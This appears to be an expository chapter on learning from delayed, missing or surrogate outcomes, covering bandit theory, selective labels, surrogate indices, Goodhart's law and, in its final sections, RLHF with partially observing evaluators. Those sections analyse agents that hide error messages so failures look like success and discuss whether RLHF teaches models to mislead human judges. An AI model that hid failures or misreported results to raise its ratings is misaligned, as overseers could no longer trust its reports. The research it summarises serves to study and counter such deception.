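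The reward lost to delay also depends on what the agent does while it waits. A common algorithm, UCB, always picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) shows that UCB can keep choosing one arm until feedback about it arrives, then do the same with the next, so it may lose reward during a separate wait for each of the K arms. An algorithm that rotates among all the arms still in contention loses reward during roughly one wait in total.

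Waiting costs more if rewards can change arbitrarily over time, because old results may no longer apply. Theorists call this the *adversarial* case. According to Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee, up to constant factors, is then

$$\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{D}$$

where D is the sum of all the delays. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100 rounds each time, the first term is about 141 and the second is 1,000. With four times as many rounds, both terms double, so the cost of delay keeps growing. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a single algorithm that comes close to the best possible regret in both the stable and the adversarial case, without knowing in advance which one it faces. Levy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General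 Function Approximation*, proves a bound of the same form for agents that see information about each case before they choose.

These results suggest that an agent can tolerate waiting for late outcomes in a stable world, but that waiting hurts its performance badly when conditions change quickly. They leave out much of what makes ordinary reinforcement learning hard, because a bandit's choice does not affect the situations it meets later.

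The theory also covers outcomes that never arrive, provided they go missing at random. If each outcome arrives with probability p, the bound on regret in the stable case grows by a factor of about 1/p. An agent that loses half its outcomes at random therefore needs about twice as many trials to learn the same amount.

### When success affects what gets recorded

Whether an outcome arrives late or goes missing often depends on what the outcome is. An advertiser learns of a click at once, but must wait until the user leaves the page to be sure there was no click, so early figures overstate the click rate. In clinical trials, some side effects take longer than others to appear. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated an extreme case with three arms, in which the best arm's successes and the other arms' failures arrived 5,000 rounds late. The rotating algorithm discarded the best arm. UCB favoured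 the worse arms at first and never recovered the reward it lost.

The size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 cases succeed and 600 fail, and the system records 90% of the successes but only 50% of the failures. It then has 360 successes, 300 failures and 340 cases with no recorded result.

| Treatment of the missing cases | Calculation | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
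| Drop them | 360 / 660 | 54.5% |
| Count them as failures | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |
| Weight each recorded case by 1 / its chance of being recorded | (360 / 0.9) / (360 / 0.9 + 300 / 0.5) | 40% |

Only weighting gives the correct rate. Each recorded success stands for 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 successes, and each recorded failure stands for two failures.

Such errors can make an agent prefer the wrong action. Suppose a second action succeeds in 500 of 1,000 cases, but the system records only 50% of its successes and 90% of its failures. Dropping the missing cases gives it a success rate of 250/700, or 35.7%, so the agent would choose the first action even though the second is better. Counting missing cases as failures also ranks them wrongly, with 25% for the second action and 36% for the first. Weighting ranks them correctly, with 50% for the second and 40% for the first.

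FutureWorld drops questions whose answers it cannot retrieve at the scheduled time. Over five days, these made up an average of 35.65% of questions, because a website had not yet published the result or the event had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes data, since some answers would have appeared a day or two later. Dropping these questions could also introduce bias. If websites reported completed launches promptly but were slow to report failed ones, the model would learn to expect too many successes. If whether a result was missing had nothing to do with the outcome, dropping the question would only make the training set smaller.

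Counting missing cases as failures makes sense once a known deadline has passed, if every success is certain to arrive by then. Before the deadline, it penalizes actions that work slowly. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2018) studies a learner that cannot tell a failure from a success that has not arrived yet, because it sees a 0 in both cases. The plant-watering robot made a similar mistake when it recorded every unseen reward as zero.

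### Where the weights come from

In general, if $y_i$ is the outcome of case i, $o_i$ is 1 if the system records it and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is the chance that the system records it, the weighted estimate of the average outcome is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{o_i\,y_i}{e_i}$$

The estimate is correct on average because a case with a 50% chance of entering the sum counts twice when it does. Bandit algorithms such as the one by Schlisselberg and colleagues use the same formula with the chance of choosing each arm, which is known exactly because the algorithm sets it.

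In the worked example, the records alone aren't enough to work out the rates of 90% and 50%. The same 360 successes, 300 failures and 340 missing cases could also occur if all the missing cases were successes, which would make the true success rate 70%, or if they were all failures, which would make it 36%. To find out, someone has to follow up a random sample of the missing cases. In the example, the sample would suggest that about 40 of the 340 were successes.

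The problem is easier when the chance that an outcome is recorded depends only on information the system already has. If one hospital reports 90% of its results and another 50%, whatever the results are, the system can estimate both rates from its own records and weight each reported result by one divided by its hospital's rate. The weighted average becomes unreliable when the chance of recording is very small, because a case with a 1% chance of being recorded counts 100 times when it is, and one unusual case can change the average considerably.

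### When the decision hides the outcome

Weighting fails completely when a case has no chance of entering the records. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a judge who denies bail never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 study of bail decisions by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists medical testing, financial audits and content moderation among the fields where the problem arises.

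If a bank approves every applicant above a certain score and nobody below it, the chance of seeing the outcome is 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. Weighting by the inverse of that chance would give a refused applicant a weight of 1/0, which is undefined. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) raises this objection to weighting in bail cases, where the law may rule out release for some defendants. A model trained only on released defendants estimates the risk of reoffending among people a judge already considered safe enough to release.

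Retraining on new data can make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately simple example, which can be put in terms of loans. Applicants fall into two groups, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which cannot be negative. Raising θ raises the predicted chance of repayment for the first group, which makes up 10% of applicants, and lowers it by the same amount for the second. With complete data, the best value is 0, which treats the groups alike. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the bank lends only to the first group. All of them repay, so retraining raises θ as far as it can go. The bank keeps refusing the other 90% of applicants, and because it never sees whether they would have repaid, retraining can't correct the mistake.

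One remedy is to compare several decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one judge might release a defendant whom another would detain. If cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, we can infer from the more lenient judge's records how some of the defendants detained by the stricter judge would have behaved if released. Those records contain no such information about defendants whom every judge would detain.

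A bank can also create the missing data by approving a random sample, say 5%, of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Each of those outcomes then gets a weight of 20, which is exact because the bank set the approval probability. The bank will lose money on some of these loans. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to collect data. For cases where such experiments are unacceptable, Valdrighi and colleagues assume upper and lower limits on how likely refused applicants were to repay, and train the model to minimize a worst-case loss within those limits.

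## Can an early measurement stand in for a late outcome?

An agent can learn from an early measurement instead of waiting for a late outcome, if the measurement predicts the outcome well. Researchers testing a drug against heart disease may look at changes in cholesterol, because counting heart attacks would take years. Statisticians call such a measurement a *surrogate*. In reinforcement learning, the reward signal can come from the surrogate, so training can start at once.

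The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the same metric, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls an "autosurrogate". A company measures the effect of a change over a short period, often seven days, and may multiply it by a conversion factor to estimate the long-run effect. If a new feature raises listening by 4% in the first week, and half of such gains have lasted in the past, the estimated long-run gain is 2%.

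### The surrogate index

One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters later. In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a single prediction of the late outcome, the *surrogate index*, and used it to estimate the effects of treatments. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to choosing who should get which treatment.

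The method needs two sets of data. The historical data, H, cover people whose late outcome Y is already known, along with their early measurements S and their background characteristics X. The new experiment, E, records each person's X, the action A and the early measurements S, but Y hasn't happened yet. A model fitted to the historical data predicts the missing outcome:

$$\tilde{Y} = \mathbb{E}_H[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

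Suppose a newspaper wants to maximize the revenue from each subscriber over three years. If past subscribers with similar backgrounds and reading habits in their first six months went on to pay $700 on average, the agent gets a reward of 700 after six months. Unlike RUDDER, the method has no actual return it can use to correct its prediction.

The experiment must assign actions at random, with odds that may depend on X, and every action must be possible for every kind of person. Beyond that, the method rests on two assumptions:

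$$\text{Surrogacy:}\quad A \perp Y \mid S, X \quad \text{in } E$$

$$\text{Comparability:}\quad Y \mid S, X, E \;\sim\; Y \mid S, X, H$$

*Surrogacy* means that once we know a person's early measurements and background, knowing which action they received doesn't help predict the late outcome. This is usually justified by arguing that the action affects the outcome only through the early measurements. A discount, for instance, might affect later revenue only through what subscribers read and pay in the first six months. *Comparability* means that people with the same early measurements and background have the same distribution of late outcomes in the experiment as in the historical data. Yang and colleagues prove that if both assumptions hold, every policy has the same average value on the index as on the true outcome, so the best policy for one is also the best for the other.

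Surrogacy can fail even when the action affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden factor affecting both the measurements and the outcome is enough to make it fail.

### Minutes that nobody chose to play

Suppose a podcast service wants to keep its listeners for a year, and its only surrogate is listening time in the first week. In the past, 60% of listeners above 30 minutes stayed for the year, compared with 20% of the others. Half of all listeners were above 30 minutes, so overall retention was

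$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 40\%$$

The service then introduces autoplay, which starts another episode whenever one ends. The share of listeners above 30 minutes rises to 70%, and the index predicts

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 48\%$$

But the extra minutes don't affect whether anyone stays, so true retention is still 40%. Whether people stay depends on how much they like the podcasts, the hidden factor in this example. That used to determine how long they listened, but autoplay adds minutes without making anyone like the podcasts more.

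Out of every 100 listeners, autoplay moves 20 above the 30-minute line, and only 4 of those 20 stay for the year. The group above the line now has 70 listeners, and 34 of them (49%) stay, down from 60%. Surrogacy fails because a listener above 30 minutes is less likely to stay if the service gave them autoplay. Comparability fails too, because the old figure of 60% no longer describes that group. Yang and colleagues describe a similar risk for newspapers. If only devoted subscribers used to read certain sections, an offer that gets other subscribers to read them would make the less devoted ones look more loyal than they are.

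In this example, the service could fix the index by counting only minutes from episodes that listeners started themselves, but it would have to know in advance that the distinction mattered.

The index could also get the direction of the effect wrong. If autoplay annoyed some listeners and true retention fell to 37%, the index would still predict a rise to 48%. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

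Choosing the best action doesn't require measuring its effect accurately. If autoplay raised retention by 1 point and the index predicted 8, the service would still be right to turn it on, ignoring costs. Yang and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, *sign preservation*, can replace the two assumptions. It requires only that any two actions rank in the same order on the index and the true outcome for each kind of person. Choosing actions by the index then works as well as choosing by the true outcome, even if the index's estimates are far too high. However, sign preservation is hard to rely on when many true effects are close to zero, because a small error can then reverse the ranking.

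### Discounts at The Boston Globe

Yang and colleagues tested the method on about 45,000 digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe*. In August 2018 they gave 806 of these subscribers a discount that cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks. They chose the recipients at random, but gave a higher chance to subscribers who seemed likely to cancel. Each discount costs the newspaper about $16 if the subscriber would have stayed anyway, so a good policy has to find the subscribers who would stay only with the discount.

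The surrogates were each subscriber's revenue over the first six months and the number of articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website. The researchers trained one policy on the index and, 18 months after the experiment began, trained another on the actual revenue to date. The policy trained on the index earned $8 less per subscriber in actual revenue over the 18 months than the other policy, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers.

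A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts, so converting early data into a long-term prediction seems to have mattered. An index built from the first month alone didn't beat giving no discounts either. The discount lasted eight weeks, so after one month nobody had reacted to the price going back up. A surrogate has to cover enough time for the main reactions to begin.

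The result is encouraging, but the confidence interval includes a loss of up to $24 per subscriber, which is sizeable compared with the gains the researchers were estimating. They also could not yet check the newspaper's real target, three-year revenue. They estimate that their policies in this experiment and a later one would bring in $4–5 million over three years, but they calculated that figure using the index itself. The newspaper's owner partly funded the research.

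### Combining early signs with late results

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) treats early measurements as partial evidence that later results can correct, whereas the surrogate index treats them as if they were conclusive. The paper studies a problem at Spotify, the audio streaming service, which wants to recommend podcasts that people keep returning to. The reward for a successful recommendation is the number of days, out of the next 59, on which the user listens to the show again. A newly released show therefore has no complete rewards for about two months.

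Each day of listening or not listening reveals part of the reward, however. The researchers fit a statistical model to older shows, which estimates how strongly listening on one day predicts listening on later days. It also separates differences between shows from differences between individual users. For a new show, the model starts from the average of the old shows and updates its estimate every day. With one early measurement e, averaged over n users, the update to the estimated reward r is

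$$\hat{r}_{\text{new}} = \hat{r}_{\text{old}} + \frac{\text{Cov}(r,e)}{\text{Var}(e) + \text{noise}/n}\,(e - \hat{e})$$

where ê is the value of e that the model expected, and the covariance and variance describe differences between shows.

For example, suppose users return to a typical show on 4 days, and 20% of users come back in the first week. Among older shows, each extra 10 percentage points in the first week went with one extra day overall. If 30% of a new show's users come back in the first week, the estimate rises to 5 days if the show has very many users, but only to 4.5 if it has so few that the noise in the first-week figure is as large as the variation between shows. The model also uses data from the remaining days as it arrives, so the actual results gradually replace the prediction.

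The algorithm chooses what to recommend using *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random value for each show from the range that is plausible under the model, then recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with little data has a wide range and sometimes gets the highest draw, so the algorithm keeps gathering evidence about it.

McDonald and colleagues tested this in simulations using 8.77 million records of real listening. They fitted the model on 200 shows and tested it on 200 newer ones. With enough users, the first eight days explained half of the variation between shows in average reward, and the first month explained 95%. An algorithm that used only whether users returned on the second day did about as well as the new method for a month. After that it stopped improving, because it had settled on shows that did well on the second day but were not the best over two months. The new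 method performed nearly as well as a hypothetical algorithm that had all 59 days of data immediately.

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in a longer paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, worked out how much the early signs should help. Their upper bound on regret is roughly

$$\text{regret} \le e^{-\text{VoPF}} \times (\text{bound when the algorithm waits for full rewards})$$

VoPF, the *value of progressive feedback*, measures how much information the incomplete records add about a show's average reward. In the paper's model, if those records would halve the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty, the bound also halves. If the records add no information, VoPF is 0 and using them is no better than waiting for the full outcome.

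They also report a two-month trial on Spotify that randomly assigned users to one of two ranking systems. The existing system predicted long-term listening using only data from users who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a fixed default score. The new system also used the incomplete records of users who had discovered a show more recently.

| Change compared with the existing system | Recently released shows | All shows |
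|---|---|---|
| New listeners per recommendation seen | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days, per recommendation seen | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days, per recommendation seen | Over +50% | Over +10% |

The number of recommendations hardly changed, so the gains came from choosing better shows and matching them to the right users. The tested system always ranked shows by its best estimate, with no deliberate exploration, so the trial supports the prediction model but doesn't test Thompson sampling. Several of the researchers worked at Spotify, which later adopted the method for all users.

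The method depends heavily on the old data. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted model with an uninformative starting point in a simulation, the advantage over waiting disappeared. The method also assumes that early listening predicts later listening during a new show's first two months as it did for old shows. If autoplay inflated the first week's figures, the estimate for a show would be too high until the later days came in. The estimate for the next new show would start with the same error unless someone refitted the model.

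### A cost for too many messages

A surrogate can also stand in for a late harm. Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly. Twice a day for 70 days, an algorithm decides whether to send a message before the user's usual brushing time. A message can improve the next brushing session, but too many may annoy users and lead them to ignore later messages.

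Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the reward in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*. The quality of a session, Q, is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The algorithm trains on

$$R = Q - C$$

$$C = \begin{cases} \xi_1\,[\bar{B} > 111]\,[\bar{A} > 0.5] + \xi_2\,[\bar{A} > 0.8] & \text{if the app sends a message} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

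Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not. B̄ is the user's average brushing quality over roughly the past week, and Ā is the share of brushing times in that week that came with a message. Both give recent sessions more weight. The researchers planned to set ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100.

Suppose the app sends a message and the user then brushes with a quality of 120. The reward depends on the past week.

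| User's recent brushing | Messages at 60% of recent sessions | Messages at 90% of recent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Good (B̄ above 111) | 120 − 100 = 20 | 120 − 200 = −80 |
| Poor (B̄ of 111 or less) | 120 − 0 = 120 | 120 − 100 = 20 |

Only sending a message can incur a penalty. Once the penalty is 100, a message is worthwhile only if it adds more than 100 seconds of good brushing. The penalty reaches 100 sooner for good brushers because the researchers believed they would tire of messages more quickly.

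An algorithm that estimated the value of future states could in principle learn this harm. The correct penalty for a message would be the amount by which it lowers the value of the user's next state. Trella and colleagues expected too little data to learn that amount, so they chose a bandit algorithm, which uses only the immediate reward, and set the penalty with a rough guess. Unlike a potential-based shaping term, this penalty does not cancel out over an episode. It is meant to change which actions the algorithm selects, so a bad guess would lead to worse decisions.

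In simulations with 72 users, the algorithm without the penalty produced the worst brushing in every setting the researchers tried. But the simulated users were programmed to become less responsive under the same conditions that triggered the penalty, with the same thresholds of 111, 0.5 and 0.8. The simulations therefore show that the penalty helps if the researchers' theory of annoyance is right, but they don't test that theory. The simulator used brushing records from only 13 people, none of whom had received messages, so the researchers also had to assume how well messages work.

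After a pilot with 10 people, the main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) reports that 79 people enrolled, but an engineering problem made the data from 7 of them unusable. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the trial had a single arm, so every participant received the app. The algorithm chose messages partly at random, so researchers can estimate how a message affects the next session. But the trial had no second group whose algorithm trained on brushing quality alone, so it can't show directly whether the cost term helped.

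Brushing quality is itself a surrogate, because the app is meant to prevent dental disease. A 70-day trial is too short to check whether people who brush better in response to messages keep healthier teeth.

### Why optimization breaks a surrogate

A surrogate may predict the outcome well in old data but stop doing so once an agent tries to raise the surrogate. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. In the podcast example, the problem gets worse as the service uses autoplay more widely.

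| Listeners above 30 minutes | Retention in that group | Predicted overall retention | True overall retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no autoplay) | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| 90% | 42% | 56% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In the last row, the agent has raised the index's prediction to its maximum. Every listener is above 30 minutes, so the service can no longer use listening time to predict who will stay. Listening time was informative only because listeners used to choose different amounts, and autoplay has removed those differences.

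An agent is likely to find actions like autoplay because they are often the easiest way to raise the surrogate. Better podcasts would raise both listening and retention, but making them is slow and expensive. The historical data may not reveal the problem, since nobody had a reason to inflate listening time before it became a reward. Yang and colleagues note that comparability is more believable when the old data include similar actions. But a strong optimizer tends to move away from those actions if an unfamiliar one has a higher predicted outcome.

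Searching through many actions also leads to overestimates, even if none of the actions changes the relationship between the index and the outcome. The action with the highest predicted effect usually has a large error in its favour. Suppose the true effects of 100 actions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the index has independent errors of the same size. If both follow a normal distribution, the best-looking action will appear to gain about 3.5 points on average, but only half of that will be real. With 10,000 actions, it will appear to gain about 5.4 points, again half real, so the overestimate grows from about 1.8 points to 2.7.

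The agent in that example still benefits from searching more widely. But if the index's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best-looking of the 10,000 actions will appear to gain about 12 points, and only about 1 of those points will be real, because the search mostly selects for errors in the index.

### Checking against true outcomes

One safeguard is to compare predictions with true outcomes when they arrive, then refit the index. The comparison should measure the effect of the action, because a surrogate can predict outcomes well in general and still rank actions badly. The podcast service could withhold autoplay from a random group of listeners. After a year, it would find 40% retention in both groups instead of the predicted 8-point difference. A sample of 1,000 listeners in each group would be enough to detect an error that large.

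Yang and colleagues ran their second experiment in July 2019, with about 95,000 subscribers and six offers, including a thank-you email, a $20 gift card and discounts of various sizes. They assigned the offers partly at random, using the policy from the first experiment to decide who was more likely to receive one. They found some evidence that the relationships in the data had changed since the first experiment, and only one offer appeared in both, so they trained the next policy on data from the second experiment alone. That policy gave about a quarter of subscribers no offer, another quarter just the thank-you email, and nearly everyone else one of the two smallest discounts.

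Checks of this kind can correct an outdated relationship or remove a surrogate that no longer works, but they can't undo decisions made before the true outcome was observed. If the outcome takes three years to observe, an agent could exploit a bad surrogate for that long before the first complete check. An intermediate check helps, as the 18-month comparison did at the newspaper, but relying on one means assuming that the effects don't reverse later.

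A successful check also applies only to the kinds of actions it covered. Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to very different offers. If the podcast service stopped counting autoplayed minutes, its agent might start sending notifications that get people to open episodes they don't enjoy. The refitted index would have been built without data on those notifications, and the service would have to wait another year to learn their effect. Limiting how far the agent can move from tested actions between checks would reduce the damage but also slow improvement.

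Finally, someone has to record the true outcome for at least some cases. If the service can follow up only the listeners who stay, refitting will reproduce the selection errors that arise when success affects what gets recorded. If nobody ever records the outcome, as with the child whom Alice's donation saves from malaria, nobody can check whether the surrogate still works. The same is true when the surrogate is a person's approval, given before the outcome is visible, and nobody follows up.

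## What happens when the evaluator judges before the outcome is visible?

Approval is a widely used surrogate. Developers have trained ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and many other language models with some form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which an evaluator picks the better of two answers or two whole trajectories. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices, and its output becomes the reward signal.

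To get numbers from choices, researchers usually assume that evaluators pick the better option more reliably when the gap is larger:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

Here G is the return the evaluator assigns to a trajectory. If trajectory A's return is 1 point higher than B's, the evaluator picks A about 73% of the time. Reward model training works back from these preferences to the returns, so a 73% preference for A implies a gap of about 1 point. With enough comparisons, it can recover every return up to a shared constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

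This reasoning assumes that the evaluator knows what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp on video. Their choices reflected how good they believed the result was, so the reward did too.

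### Scoring a trajectory by its log

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues, works out what RLHF learns in this situation. In their model the agent sees the full state, but the evaluator sees only some observations O(s) of the trajectory s. From these the evaluator forms a belief B about which trajectory took place, and scores s by the average return under that belief:

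$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Two trajectories that look the same to the evaluator get the same score, however different they are. Ordinary RLHF treats these scores as the true returns and trains the agent to maximize them.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

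When only the driver appears in the log, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have hidden a failure. If the evaluator considers these equally likely, the score is the average of 1 and −5, which is −2.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver installed, agent stopped | Driver | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | Driver and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
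| CUDA failed, error visible | Driver and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver | −5 | −2 |

Hiding the error makes a failure 1 point worse but raises its score by 2 points. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the two policies that attempt the installation compare as follows.

| Policy | Average true return | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt CUDA, show errors | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 |
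| Attempt CUDA, hide errors | (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 | (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 |

The honest policy is better, but RLHF selects the one that hides errors. With these rewards, it will keep doing so unless the evaluator thinks that at least five in six driver-only logs conceal a failure.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far the evaluator's score is above or below the truth:

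$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

E⁺ is the overestimation error and E⁻ the underestimation error. Two definitions use these errors to compare the policy that RLHF selects with the policy that is truly best. The selected policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and average score are both higher than the best policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

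In the CUDA example, hiding errors results in deceptive inflation. The policy that hides errors has an average overestimation error of 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, while the honest policy has none.

Overjustification appears when the evaluator is more suspicious and the task is harder. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log showing only the driver installation hides a failure. The best policy is to install the driver and stop, which has a true return of 1. But the evaluator scores that log at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. An agent that attempts CUDA and shows the error when it fails has an average score and true return of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5. RLHF selects this policy, so the agent loses 3.5 points of true return to avoid looking dishonest. In another of the paper's examples, a doctoral student spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much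 work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

A theorem in the paper shows that these are the only two possibilities. Suppose that the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, that the policy with the highest score is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy does not have the highest score. The policy with the highest score must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy π, let J be its average true return and J_obs its average score. Averaging the two errors over the policy's trajectories gives

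$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

Replacing the truly best policy with the highest-scoring one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference J_obs − J grows. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, either overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. A rise in overestimation with a higher score meets one of the definitions, and a fall in underestimation with a lower true return meets the other.

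The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, and it applies to an agent that has fully optimized its score. It also doesn't cover agents that report their own results to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures the owner that the savings are growing.

### When the true return can be recovered

If the evaluator sees the whole trajectory, comparisons determine the true return up to a constant. The errors also disappear, on average, if the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. An evaluator who knew that the agent always attempts CUDA and always hides errors would know from a driver-only log that the CUDA attempt had failed. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training keeps changing the policy, so the evaluator would have to keep up with every change.

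A more practical approach is to leave the evaluator's view incomplete but have the learning algorithm correct for it. If the designer knows what the evaluator believes after each observation, the algorithm can look for returns that would explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. The true return is then recoverable, up to a constant, exactly when

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}$$

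The set ker **B** contains every change to the returns that the evaluator's averaging would cancel out, so no comparison could reveal it. The set im Γ contains the returns that some reward on individual states can produce. The condition requires that the two sets share only the zero change. Lang and colleagues call any other changes they share the *ambiguity*.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so comparisons reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, true returns of 11 for both would lead to the same choices as returns of 1 for success with errors shown and 21 for success with errors hidden. An algorithm that settled on the second pair would teach the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's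 beliefs.

In a similar example with a different package, the default log doesn't report success, and the agent can accept a small penalty to get a detailed log. The ambiguity disappears in this case, even though the evaluator can't distinguish an unreported success from stopping early. Every state in which the agent stops early, or that it passes through before stopping, also occurs in trajectories that the evaluator can identify, and comparisons between those trajectories determine the value of stopping early. Because the algorithm is given the probability that the evaluator assigns to each possibility, it can then calculate the value of an unreported success.

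Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these two examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy every time. The corrected algorithm chose the best policy in three cases, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return.

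The designer would first have to find out what a real evaluator believes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. An evaluator's beliefs may therefore depend on how a company briefs its evaluators. Because people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, Lang and Forré assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of a few features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If the evaluator approved because the ball seemed to be in the hand, the algorithm can credit grasping rather than the movement that produced the illusion. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the value of every combination of features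 that can occur. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to estimate these beliefs, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal.

### Do language models learn to mislead evaluators?

The best-known experiment on this question is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long stories were correct. They reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks.

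Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the earlier paper's code. In the story task, the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer, and it didn't give the reward model the story at all. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance.

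The rerun covered only one of the original settings and did not repeat the part with human judges. The original paper's first author told the researchers who did the rerun that the study had deliberately left out the story, because human judges in earlier research had not seen it either. The two results are still consistent. A reward model that cannot check an answer against the story is in the position of an evaluator who cannot see the outcome, and training improved accuracy a great deal once the reward model had access to the story.

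Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. They doubt that the experiment tells us much about the usual practice of training on feedback from paid annotators. An annotator who has the story can check an answer before rating it, but a customer who asks a chatbot which television to buy can't check the advice until the television arrives.

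### Showing the evaluator what happens next

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies that kind of advice. The evaluator here mispredicts what will happen, rather than misjudging what has already happened as in Lang's model, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making the customer too optimistic. The paper proposes *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), in which a language model simulates the customer's decision and its consequences after the conversation, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing them.

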